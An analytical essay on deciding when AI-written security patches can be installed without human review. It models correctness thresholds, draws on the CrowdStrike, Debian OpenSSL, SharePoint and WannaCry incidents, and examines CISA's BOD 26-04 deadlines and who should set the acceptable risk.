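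When all the agents started at once, the fast, careless ones tended to win, so Kim and colleagues put the agents that had more often been correct at the front of each worker's list. Workers running in parallel use models from different companies, so one company's usage limits can't hold up all of them.

Suppose a careful agent produces a plausible patch for 60% of flaws, and 90% of those patches are correct. A careless agent always produces a plausible patch, but only 40% are correct. If they race and the careless agent always wins, q is 0.40. If the careful agent goes first and the careless one is used only when it fails, q is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, which is above the shop's threshold. The shop can do better still by recording which agent wrote each patch, installing the careful agent's patches immediately, and holding the careless agent's for the engineer.

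When a new crash arrives, the system also checks whether an existing patch stops it. When it writes a new patch, it checks whether that patch also stops the crashes an older one was meant to fix. If so, it merges the two and reports the newer one. This avoids sending developers several patches for one flaw. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can also produce a single large patch for unrelated problems, which would be harder to review or roll back.

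In the final, PatchIsland fixed 31 of 43 flaws (72%), the most of any system. The 43 are apparently the flaws that Team Atlanta's own system had proved, and it is a coincidence that all the teams together also patched 43.

### From the contest to real software

In the contest, the systems submitted patches without human approval, but the patches went only into copies of the projects. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these when the final ended, with patches for 11, and *SoK* later counted 25, with patches for 12. The organisers and two partner organisations report such flaws privately to each project's maintainers, along with the proofs and advice on repairs. They keep the details secret until a fix is out or 90 days have passed. The maintainers decide what to merge, so the systems could not change real software on their own.

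There is some evidence that the maintainers would have approved. PatchIsland's patch for an unplanned flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, was identical to the one the project adopted. But one match is too few to estimate an acceptance rate for the 12.

The contest systems are also awkward for an ordinary business to run. They used large groups of rented machines and budgets of hundreds of dollars per project, but *SoK* notes that small teams need something cheap that runs on a single computer. DARPA and its partner agency set aside another $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrate their systems into critical infrastructure software.

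Several companies offer patching agents. GitHub has Agentic Autofix, where customers decide what to merge, and Google DeepMind has CodeMender. OpenAI and Anthropic also have agents that look for security flaws and propose fixes. Before letting any of these act alone, a customer should check the company's current documentation for who approves a patch, whether any class of patch can go live without approval, and whether the customer can switch that off. The answers can differ between products and change between releases, so they are worth rechecking after each update.

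### From acceptance rates to losses

A company may report how many of its agent's patches maintainers have accepted, but that count means little without the number submitted. Ninety accepted patches are impressive if the agent submitted 100 and poor if it submitted 300.

Even a proper acceptance rate is not the correctness rate q. Reviewers miss some bad patches, so if they accept every good patch and catch a share d of the bad ones, the acceptance rate is

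a = 1 − d(1 − q),

which gives

q = 1 − (1 − a) / d.

With an acceptance rate of 90%, q is 0.83 if reviewers catch 60% of bad patches but only 0.50 if they catch 20%. The shop should skip approval in the first case and wait for it in the second, although the company would advertise the same 90% in both. If reviewers also reject some good patches, q is higher than the formula gives.

The company's own staff may also have screened the patches before sending them out. If an agent is right half the time and the company's reviewers catch 60% of the bad patches, 71% of the patches that reach the maintainers are correct. When a customer lets the same agent install patches directly, without that review, only 50% are correct.

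To learn about losses, an operator has to look at what happened after patches were installed, which contest scores and acceptance rates don't measure. Contest organisers choose how many points to award or deduct. If AIxCC had deducted 10 points for each wrong patch, a patch would have needed more than a 60% chance of being correct to be worth submitting, and Theori would presumably have built a more cautious system.

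Acceptance rates count every bad patch equally, but some bad patches can cost far more than others. If 5% of one agent's patches are bad and each bad one stops a payment system at a cost of $2 million, the expected loss is $100,000 per patch. If 20% of another agent's patches are bad but each bad one costs only $10,000 to fix, the expected loss is $2,000 per patch. The second agent would be much safer to leave unsupervised, despite its lower acceptance rate.

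## Cases of harmful, incomplete and late patches

The shop's figures of $500,000 for a bad patch and $2 million for a breach are invented. Four real incidents give a better idea of how large such losses can be and how long they can last. The incidents were an outage, a new flaw, a flaw that a patch left open, and a patch that hospitals installed too late.

### An outage: CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers' computers a new file of patterns for recognising attacks. The file did not fix a flaw, as a patch would, but it reached the machines automatically for the same reason that people hurry patches, to keep up with attackers.

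CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The software defined patterns of this type as comparing 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for five months because every earlier pattern accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never read it. One of the new patterns required a particular value there. When the program tried to read that value, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

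CrowdStrike had tested this type of pattern by hand and with 12 automated test cases, all of which accepted anything in the 21st position. A stress test with a sample pattern and several earlier releases to customers had also gone well. An automatic validator then approved the new file, but the validator had been built on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

An engineer who read the new file would probably have approved it too, because the pattern was reasonable and the mistake was in code from February. The review catch rate d for this fault was therefore probably close to zero. Running the file on one Windows computer would have revealed the problem almost immediately, because the crash came the next time Windows reported that two programs were communicating.

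According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million Windows systems went into a restart loop. Many were back within hours. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of machines online was above 97% of its pre-update level after five days and about 99% after ten, which is within the normal weekly variation.

The company's analysis doesn't give a financial cost. If a technician had to spend 15 minutes on each machine, the repairs took 2 million hours, or $100 million at $50 an hour, not counting lost business. That is only $12.50 per machine, but the total is large because every machine received the same file at once, an extreme case of the correlated failure discussed earlier. The fault doesn't seem to have given attackers access. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that they could not have used it to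 take over a machine. The company has an interest in that conclusion, though it says that others have reviewed the analysis.

### A new flaw: Debian's OpenSSL, 2006 to 2008

OpenSSL is a library that many programs use to encrypt connections and to create the secret keys for doing so. Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, distributes its own version of the library. In 2006 Debian's Kurt Roeckx removed two lines from the part of OpenSSL that generates random numbers. A user had reported that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, gave warnings about that code (Edge, 2008, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*). The change was not meant to fix a security flaw.

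Removing one of the lines was harmless, but removing the other took away almost all the randomness. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* points out that the two lines looked nearly the same in context and that one was already known to be safe to disable. It was natural to assume the other was too.

Before removing the two lines, Roeckx asked about the change on the openssl-dev mailing list. He wrote on 1 May 2006 that removing both seemed the best option, but that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG", the random number generator. The only effect he could see was that the generator might receive less randomness. Few people replied, and none objected. One, writing from an OpenSSL address, favoured removing the lines if it helped with debugging.

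After the flaw became public, Ben Laurie of the OpenSSL team said that Roeckx had used the wrong list. But OpenSSL's website described that list as the place to discuss the library's development, and OpenSSL's documentation did not mention the address Laurie recommended. Edge does think that Roeckx should have sent OpenSSL the change itself. Roeckx had probably not made clear that he was asking on Debian's behalf, or that he meant to send the change to Debian's users. The person who replied may have thought he was giving advice about a debugging session. An organisation that counts such an exchange as approval will overestimate d.

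The Debian OpenSSL flaw lasted for up to two years, until Weimer (2008) announced it in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*. Programs worked normally, and the keys looked like any others. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), one user admits that he noticed the problem nearly a year before the announcement but didn't report it. The keys depended only on the type of machine and the number the operating system gave the running program. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, counts 294,912 possible keys for each key size. An attacker who can test 100 a second could try them all in 49 minutes.

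The total damage is hard to estimate because installing the corrected software didn't repair the keys. Owners had to find and replace every key they had made with the faulty version. A weak login key remained weak even when its owner copied it to a server running a different operating system. Passwords sent over a connection set up with weak keys were also at risk, according to the Debian Wiki.

Many owners were slow to replace their keys. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with vulnerable certificates. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% still were almost six months later. Heninger cites a 2013 survey that found the weak keys on 31,111 machines that accept remote logins, or 0.34% of the surveyed machines that had RSA keys, a common type. According to the user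 who had kept quiet, attackers were still exploiting the flaw in 2024.

Most of this loss came late, so reviewing the change five days after installing it would have prevented nearly all of it. But the reviewer would have needed to know what the second line did, and when Roeckx asked, he could not find anyone who knew.

### A flaw left open: SharePoint, July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and many organisations run it on their own servers. In May 2025, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, researchers combined two flaws to take over a SharePoint server without logging in. Microsoft released patches for both flaws on 8 July, according to Information Security Buzz.

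Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) says that the July update only "partially addressed" the vulnerabilities, but it doesn't describe how the company tested the patches. According to heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint*, the security company Kaspersky bypassed one of the patches by adding a slash to a web address. A tester who tried a few simple variations of the original attack would probably have found the gap.

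According to Greenbone's *ToolShell*, a security company announced on 14 July that it had reproduced the attack from Berlin. Sophos' *SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* (2025) dates the first known break-ins to 17 July. Microsoft had released new updates for all supported versions by 21 July, so some customers lacked a complete fix for 13 days after the first patch, and attacks were under way for the last four of those days.

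Claremont Graduate University (2025) reported that attackers had compromised at least 85 servers in 29 organisations, including governments and multinational companies, by 20 July. This early count is probably too low. Microsoft told customers to replace the servers' cryptographic keys as well as install the new updates, because an intruder who had copied the old keys could still use them to get back in after the updates.

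It is unclear how much of the damage came from the incomplete patches. At first most people assumed that the attackers had bypassed them. heise online later reported that the attacks of 17 July had used the two original flaws. If so, the victims were presumably servers without the July patches. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) also describes the bypasses as not actively exploited. But according to Greenbone's timeline, researchers had noted a bypass of patched servers by 18 July.

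If heise online is right, customers who installed the incomplete patch on 8 July were better off than those who waited. The patch didn't close the flaw, but it stopped the attack that criminals used first and gave those customers a few more days. In the shop's model, a patch like this counts as incorrect, yet it still avoids part of the breach loss pL. But an administrator who had installed it might assume the flaw was fixed and overlook the second update.

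Customers could also disconnect SharePoint from the internet until a fix was available, which CISA advised for those who couldn't turn on a malware scan built into Windows. This would cause little disruption for an office that uses SharePoint only internally, but a lot for one that uses it to share documents with its own customers.

### A late patch: WannaCry, May 2017

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began exploiting the flaw on 12 May, 59 days later. Within a day it had infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018). None of the 80 English hospital trusts that WannaCry disrupted had applied the patch.

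The patch came from the vendor and had been in use elsewhere for two months. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, sent alerts about the patch in March and April but had no power to make trusts install it. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had installed it. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

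The trusts had some reason to hesitate. The Open University explains that a badly applied patch could make a clinical system unusable, and that many trusts preferred the security risk to the clinical one. Some machines, such as MRI scanners, also ran an old version of Windows that only the supplier could update. But most infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available.

A researcher activated a hidden off switch in WannaCry on the evening of the attack, and the health service ended its emergency response a week later. Patching became much faster once it was urgent, and by 17 May IT staff had reinstalled and patched systems at 95% of the 595 family doctors' practices that WannaCry had infected.

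WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts. Another 46 suffered disruption without reporting an infection, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Five hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere. The health service counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and used the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. At least 139 patients had an urgent appointment for suspected cancer cancelled, although nobody reported harm to a patient.

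The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimates that the attack cost £92 million. Of this, £19 million is for lost care, assuming the attack disrupted 1% of care for a week. The other £73 million is for IT work, nearly all of it in the following weeks. The department had only a few anecdotal reports of actual spending, so it estimated the IT costs from the size of each organisation and how badly the attack had disrupted it. The total is therefore very rough, and it does not include the cost of delays to cancer appointments.

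The £92 million averages about £390,000 for each of the 236 trusts. Suppose that 5% of such patches are bad and that testing catches 60% of the bad ones. By the shop's formula, a trust that knew the attack was coming should have held the patch back only if a bad one would have cost it more than £12 million. Nobody knew, and if the chance of such an attack during those two months was 5%, the limit falls to about £620,000. A failed clinical system could easily cost a hospital more than that.

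The trusts' caution was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. But waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to test the patch, and that shouldn't take two months. The National Audit Office reports that managing their firewalls properly would have guarded the trusts against infection, whether or not they had patched.

### Why famous cases are poor averages

B is the average loss from all bad patches, but these cases are famous because their losses were unusually large or long-lasting. Suppose one bad patch in 1,000 costs $100 million and the other 999 cost $10,000 each. The average is about $110,000. A manager who estimates B from the famous case alone will overestimate it by a factor of about 900, and one who ignores that case will underestimate it by a factor of 11.

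Patches that work go unreported, so the cases can't show how often patches fail. The studies of average failure rates are much better evidence for that. Similarly, a trust that installed Microsoft's patch in March 2017 and escaped WannaCry that May doesn't appear in the accounts of the damage, which makes the benefit of prompt patching easy to overlook. None of the four cases gives a failure rate for AI-written patches.

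A small organisation can learn more from how long these faults lasted than from the total damage they caused. The shop can't lose 8 million computers, but it could easily have a weak key for two years or a partly fixed vulnerability for 13 days.

### Staged rollout

After the outage, CrowdStrike changed how it releases detection content. A new file now goes to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups. At each stage the company collects data for a while and withdraws the file if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose when and where to receive these updates.

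The effect of a staged rollout is easy to calculate. Let f be the share of machines that get the patch first and v the chance that the organisation notices a breakage there before going on. If a bad patch would break every machine, the expected outage loss, as a share of the loss without staging, is

f + (1 − f)(1 − v).

If 1% of machines get the patch first and the organisation notices 90% of breakages in time to stop the rollout, the expected loss is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 11% of the loss from patching every machine at once. Nearly all of that remaining loss comes from breakages that nobody notices in time. Shrinking the first group to 0.1% of machines would lower the figure only to 10%, but noticing 99% of breakages would lower it to 2%. CrowdStrike's fault would have been very hard to miss, so with 1% of machines in the first group, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million.

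The first group also has to be large enough to include a machine that breaks. If a patch breaks one machine in 100, the group needs about 300 machines for a 95% chance of including one. The group also has to resemble the remaining machines. A hospital that tries a patch on its office computers, for example, learns little about how the patch will affect its scanners.

Meanwhile the flaw stays open on the other machines, and an attacker may need only one of them. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and there is a 10% chance that a patch closes the flaw but breaks every machine, at a cost of $5 million. The expected outage loss is $500,000 without staging and $54,500 with it, so staging saves about $446,000. The company has to weigh this saving against the risk of a breach during the trial. As in the shop's case, a breach would cost $2 million.

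| Exploit rate λ | Expected breach loss from a one-day trial | Longest trial that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 a day | $4,000 | 126 days |
| 0.02 a day | $40,000 | 13 days |
| 0.2 a day | $363,000 | 30 hours |

The last column is an upper limit, and it assumes that a longer trial finds no more breakages than a short one. A company should end the trial once more waiting is unlikely to reveal much. An hour may be enough to reveal a fault that crashes machines at once, and even a company under heavy attack can wait that long.

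Staging also lowers the correctness rate that a patch needs. An organisation might have many servers but otherwise the same figures as the shop, including a five-day wait for review. If its $500,000 bad-patch loss (B) came entirely from outages, staging would cut B to $54,500 and q* from 0.61 to 0.15. If only half came from outages and the rest from flaws that the patch added or left open, B would be about $277,000 and q* would be 0.47.

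The difference is large because a trial rarely reveals a security flaw. A trial group would have seen nothing wrong with Debian's OpenSSL, for example. Somebody still has to test the patched program by attacking it, and can do so on the first few machines during the trial.

Jenkins and colleagues note that not everyone can stage a rollout. But even the shop can get part of the benefit by sending a few visitors to a second, patched copy of the program, as long as both copies can use the same order records.

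### Rollback

A trial saves money only if the organisation can undo the damage on the machines patched first. If it can remove the patch remotely, a breakage may last ten minutes. If ten technicians have to repair 1,000 machines individually, at 15 minutes each, the last one is back after 25 hours. A machine that keeps restarting may never stay up long enough to receive a correction, so the tool that removes a patch should not depend on the software that the patch changes. One solution is for the machine to keep the old version and start it automatically after two or three failed attempts to start the new one.

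Rollback can't restore everything. Jenkins and colleagues mention a Microsoft patch from 2018 that deleted files from users' home directories. Uninstalling such a patch stops further deletions, but the files can be recovered only if someone has a copy. Keys and passwords can be an even bigger problem, because people may not realise they need replacing. The shop should save a copy of its order records before its agent installs a patch automatically. If the engineer later finds the patch had left the server open to attack, he should change every key and password stored on it.

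## How system criticality changes the required correctness rate

The break-even rate depends on the breach loss and the bad-patch loss, so a patch can be good enough for one system and too risky for another running identical software. Official patching rules give some evidence of how institutions weigh the two losses, because a shorter deadline leaves less time for testing.

### CISA's directive of June 2026

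*BOD 26-04*, an order CISA issued on 10 June 2026, sets deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to fix known flaws. Each deadline depends on whether the vulnerable machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attack gives total or partial control of the machine. CISA publishes the last three for every CVE number, so an agency only has to determine which of its machines are exposed.

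The directive's table sets a deadline for each of the 16 combinations. CERT/CC, a software-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduces the full table in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. A condensed version follows.

| Factors that apply | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Known exploitation, alone or with one other factor | 14 days |
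| Public exposure, with either an automatable attack or total control | 14 days |
| Public exposure alone | 60 days |
| An automatable attack on an unexposed machine, with or without total control | 60 days |
| Total control alone, or no factor | Next major upgrade or rebuild |

If a flaw in the three-day tier is in the KEV catalog and gives total control, the agency must also check the machine for signs of a break-in.

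The three-day tier covers flaws with at least three of the four factors, as Federal News Network reports. CyberScoop's account is accurate but incomplete, because it mentions only flaws with all four. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) claims that every KEV-listed flaw that gives total control must be fixed within three days, but the table allows 14 if the machine is not exposed and the attack can't be automated.

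Few flaws should fall into this tier. When CISA analysed one unnamed civilian agency, 1% of the flaws needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Other agencies may have a different mix, and they don't have to meet the deadlines until 7 December 2026.

The four factors mostly concern λ, although the degree of control also bears on the breach loss L. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* reports CISA's finding that intruders seldom need a software flaw once they are inside a network, because they typically move around with tools that are already there. This is why exposure matters so much, and why an automatable flaw that gives total control of an internal machine can wait 60 days if nobody is known to have exploited it.

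However, the deadlines don't equalise the risk. At an exploit rate of 5% a day, a machine has a 14% chance of a breach within three days, compared with 1.2% within 60 days at a rate of 0.02% a day. CISA would have had to set a deadline of about six hours to bring the first machine's risk down to the second's. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet the three-day deadline.

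### What the directive leaves out

The table has no input for the harm a bad patch could cause. A payroll server and a federal hospital's records system get the same deadline if their four answers match, even though an outage would do far more harm at the hospital.

Agencies have some room for exceptions. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that agencies should install the available patch by default, but contact CISA if it is extremely difficult to implement. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, lets providers miss the deadlines for KEV-listed flaws if they have "valid technical reasons". Either exception could cover a patch that is likely to stop an important service, but neither sets a minimum for the expected harm.

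Under CISA's voluntary performance goals, as quoted by the patching company Action1, an organisation that can't patch a machine without substantially compromising availability or safety should protect it in other ways, such as separating it from the rest of the network, and record what it did.

An agency may also get a longer deadline if it takes a machine off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. For an automatable flaw that gives total control and isn't in the KEV catalog, the deadline goes from three days to 60. If the flaw is in the catalog, the agency still has three days.

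The table also has no input for q. It sets a deadline for fixing a flaw regardless of who wrote the patch or how often such patches work. The Wiley Rein alert notes that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws with no available patch, which are the flaws an agency would most want its own agent to patch. A three-day deadline therefore limits how long an agency can spend reviewing such a patch, but doesn't justify installing it unreviewed.

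Under CISA's accompanying guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, an agency dealing with the most urgent flaws should save the contents of the machine's memory before applying the patch, and finish both within 24 hours. Those contents disappear when the machine loses power, so an agent that installs even a good patch and restarts a server ten minutes after an alert may erase the only sign of an intruder already inside, whom the patch won't remove. An operator who wants patches to go live automatically should have the agent copy the memory first.

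### The SSVC deployer tree

CISA's table is a simplified form of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces a severity score with a short series of questions. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives a version for deployers, the organisations that run the software. Deployers assess whether attackers are exploiting the flaw or a public proof of concept exists, how exposed the system is, whether the attack can be automated, and how much human harm would follow.

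Human impact combines people's safety with the organisation's ability to do its essential work, and is rated from low to very high. The 72 combinations of answers lead to one of four instructions: defer the patch, install it during scheduled maintenance, install it sooner, or act immediately. Only three combinations call for immediate action. In all three, attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the system is openly accessible, and its human impact is high or very high.

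In this tree, a greater human impact can only make a patch more urgent. When nobody is exploiting a flaw on an isolated machine and an attack can't be automated, the deployer defers the patch if the human impact is low and installs it at the next scheduled maintenance if the impact is very high. When attackers are exploiting an automatable flaw on an internet server, the deployer installs the patch sooner than usual if the impact is low and immediately if it is very high.

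This makes sense to the extent that human impact raises L. But when lives depend on a system, a bad patch can also kill people, and the tree has no input for that risk. Under CERT/CC's definition of "immediate", the deployer should pause regular operations if necessary. A hospital that followed this advice might cause the kind of disruption it was trying to prevent, although a planned pause at least gives staff time to prepare.

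CISA left human impact out of its table. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, describes another version of SSVC with an input called "Mission and Well-Being", and recommends that agencies consider it alongside the directive's four factors. Netzer works for Nucleus, which sells software for doing this, but the advice seems sound. An agency would also need to consider the harm a patch could cause, because this input covers only the harm from an attack.

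Both rules assume that the patch works. CERT/CC treats the analysis of a deployed system as finished once the deployer has applied the fix. A machine-written patch may not have fixed the flaw, so it would be better to keep the case open until someone has attacked the patched system and failed.

### Power systems and medical devices

Patching rules tend to allow more time for equipment that can hurt people when it stops. The reliability standards for North America's power grid have long given utilities 35 days to evaluate a newly released patch, and another 35 to install it or write a dated plan to reduce the risk another way. Where technically feasible, utilities must also test a change to the most important control systems before it goes live. Unlike CISA's table, these standards therefore account for the danger that a change disrupts the system.

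Claroty, which sells security products for industrial and medical equipment, warns that such equipment seldom has routine maintenance windows because any downtime affects operations. Many manufacturers of industrial systems also require customers to run a particular patch level, so a plant that installs its own agent's fix may lose the manufacturer's support. B should include that loss even if the fix is perfect.

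The US regulator, the FDA, has long held that it usually doesn't need to review a change made only to strengthen a medical device's security. Claroty's claim that healthcare organisations need FDA approval to install security updates on these devices is therefore at best too broad. The manufacturer still has to show that the device works safely after the change, which takes time even without FDA review. A hospital can't shorten this by having an agent rewrite an infusion pump's software, because the hospital lacks the manufacturer's tests and much of its knowledge of how the pump can fail. It can more easily let an agent tighten the firewall in front of the pump.

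### Why administrators want to test patches themselves

According to a NIST practice guide, many organisations struggle to test patches before installing them. The faulty Microsoft patches that Jenkins and colleagues tracked show that administrators still have good reason to try. A vendor can't test every combination of settings and other programs that its customers use, so an administrator who tries the patch on a copy of their own system may find a fault the vendor couldn't have found.

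This is a reason to test a patch locally, but software can do much of that testing, so it's a weaker reason to make every patch wait for a person. A person sometimes knows things that no test covers, for example that the pharmacy closes its accounts on the last night of the month and can't tolerate even a short outage then. But an organisation can record many such facts in advance as times when the agent may not install anything.

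Fear of blame probably matters too, given Souppaya and Scarfone's remark about self-inflicted outages. This evidence doesn't show how much of the insistence on human testing comes from that fear and how much from experience of bad patches. An organisation could reduce the fear by deciding beforehand who is accountable for a patch that the agent installs under an agreed rule.

Practitioners who criticise CISA's directive mostly object to its speed. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch within three days. Carpenter (2026) points out in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* that these are calendar days, so the weekend takes up most of the deadline for a flaw announced on a Friday. He expects the deadline to be particularly difficult for large organisations with a change advisory board, which must approve changes before anyone makes them.

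If such a board meets once a week and flaws arrive at random, 57% of them will wait more than three days for the next meeting. The board could meet more often, or it could approve a class of patches in advance, such as small changes to exposed servers that have passed a fixed set of tests. People would then approve the rule instead of each patch, and would have time to think about it.

### Four systems compared

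Four illustrative systems show how criticality affects q*. As in the shop's case, review takes five days, costs nothing, and catches 60% of bad patches.

| System | λ per day | L | B | pL | dB | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web application under attack | 0.05 | $3m | $100,000 | $664,000 | $60,000 | 0.08 |
| Internal office server | 0.0005 | $1m | $100,000 | $2,500 | $60,000 | 0.96 |
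| Exposed hospital records system | 0.02 | $20m | $5m | $1.9m | $3m | 0.61 |
| Isolated plant controller | 0.0002 | $50m | $20m | $50,000 | $12m | 0.996 |

The office server is the least critical of the four systems and the plant controller is the most critical, but both need a patch that is almost certain to be right. The hospital and the online shop have the same threshold because both of the hospital's losses are ten times the shop's.

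The exploit rate has the largest effect here. If the plant's operators connected the controller to the internet and its λ rose to 0.05, q* would fall from 0.996 to 0.52. If the web application had the controller's λ of 0.0002, its q* would rise from 0.08 to 0.95. The losses can also have a large effect. If the hospital had a reliable paper backup, so that a bad patch cost it only $500,000, its q* would fall from 0.61 to 0.14, but its deadline under CISA's table would stay the same.

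An agent whose patches are right 88% of the time is accurate enough for the web application and the hospital but not for the other two systems. The best agents in *PatchBench* achieved about that rate once their patches had passed every check available to an operator. The result is the same at 81%, the figure for Codex after a manual audit. However, those experiments used flaws in C and C++ projects, and a hospital's software may be quite different.

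A threshold also doesn't measure how much a wrong decision would cost. With this agent, installing an unreviewed patch on the office server would cost about $5,000 more on average than waiting, while on the plant controller it would cost about $1.4 million more. Delay can be about as costly where λ is high. For the hospital, patching at once would save about $1.3 million.

CISA's table fits these results fairly well, even without an input for B. The office server and the plant controller could both wait for the next upgrade, as long as their flaws are not in the KEV catalog and attackers can't automate an attack. The web application would have a three-day deadline if an attack could be automated or gave total control, and the hospital would have one if both were true. But an agency that took "three days" to mean "install whatever is ready" would treat thresholds of 0.08 and 0.61 as the same.

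If the hospital could finish its review within the three days, q* would rise to 0.72, so a tight deadline strengthens the case for human review if it makes the reviewer faster. The plant's review can take much longer. Even if it took the full 70 days that the power-grid standards allow, the plant's q* would still be 0.95, and the review would have to take more than five months before an agent that is right 88% of the time became good enough to patch without approval.

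### Harms that are hard to price

A bad patch on a hospital system might kill a patient, but q* can be calculated without putting deaths and dollars on one scale, which many people object to doing. Because q* depends on the ratio of the two losses, the unit cancels, and both can be measured in deaths. If an attack on the hospital would cause 0.4 deaths on average and a bad patch 0.1, q* is 0.61, the same as for losses of $20 million and $5 million.

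The hospital can also do the calculation once in deaths and once in money. If installing the patch now is better in both, the hospital can go ahead without agreeing on a price for each death. It needs that price only when the two calculations give different answers, for example if a breach would mainly leak records while a bad patch would hide patients' allergies from their doctors.

Even then, a rough range for B may be enough to decide. With an agent that is right 88% of the time, the hospital does better to patch now as long as B is below about $23 million. Suppose a bad patch costs $5 million and one bad patch in 50 also kills a patient. Waiting would be the better choice only if the hospital valued that death at more than $900 million, and people who disagree about the price of a life may well agree that this is too high. If each bad patch killed two patients on average, the threshold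 would fall to about $9 million per death. US transport regulators use roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, so by that value the hospital should wait for the review.

Another objection is that harming a patient through one's own action is worse than failing to stop an attacker from harming him. Someone who holds this view can give extra weight to harm from bad patches. But with the hospital's original figures, an agent that is right 88% of the time would fall short of the required rate only if that harm counted more than four and a half times as much as the same harm from an attack. So large a difference would be hard to defend when both patients suffer the same injury and the hospital could foresee both.

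Some people would refuse to trade any risk to life for any amount of money. On a system where only a bad patch could hurt anyone, a hospital following that principle would hold every patch for review, however much the delay cost. The principle doesn't settle what to do if an attack could also kill, because waiting then risks lives too. Few hospitals could apply it consistently, since they accept small risks to patients whenever they limit spending on staff.

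The dispute over prices hardly matters for the plant controller. Giving more weight to deaths from a bad patch moves q* closer to 1. Giving more weight to deaths from an attack would lower q*, but a breach would have to cost about $1.6 billion, more than 30 times the assumed amount, before a patch with an 88% chance of being right was worth installing unreviewed.

### Who may accept the risk

The people who decide when to patch often bear only part of the loss from a breach. Suppose customers whose data leaks bear $2.5 million of the web application's $3 million breach loss. If the operator counts only its own $500,000, it will calculate a q* of 0.35 instead of 0.08 and hold back patches that its customers would want installed.

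The plant's owner could make the opposite mistake. If $18 million of the $20 million loss from a bad patch falls on neighbours and the owner leaves it out, q* drops from 0.996 to 0.96, so the owner would tolerate one bad patch in 25 instead of one in about 240.

Insurance can make this worse. CERT/CC gives better insurance as an example of how a deployer can reduce the financial impact of a flaw, but warns that the policy's limit may be too low. A policy that repays the plant for an outage lowers B for the plant but does nothing for an injured neighbour. The calculation must still include the harm to the neighbour, whether or not the owner is insured.

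An operator can reasonably accept a risk to its own sales, but it is less clear that it may accept one on behalf of patients or neighbours, most of whom don't know the choice exists. It can't ask them about every patch, and waiting doesn't avoid the problem, because that also exposes them to a risk without their consent, in this case from attackers.

The patching agent shouldn't set the correctness rate it must meet, and neither should its vendor, which gains when customers skip reviews. An engineer who gets an alert at two in the morning is badly placed to weigh a hospital ward's safety against a possible breach. The hospital's board could set the rule beforehand, with advice from the clinicians who would have to work through an outage. It could publish the parts that attackers couldn't use and change the rule when a patch goes wrong. Where the people at risk get nothing from the system,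 as with a plant's neighbours, a public regulator has a better claim to decide than the owner.
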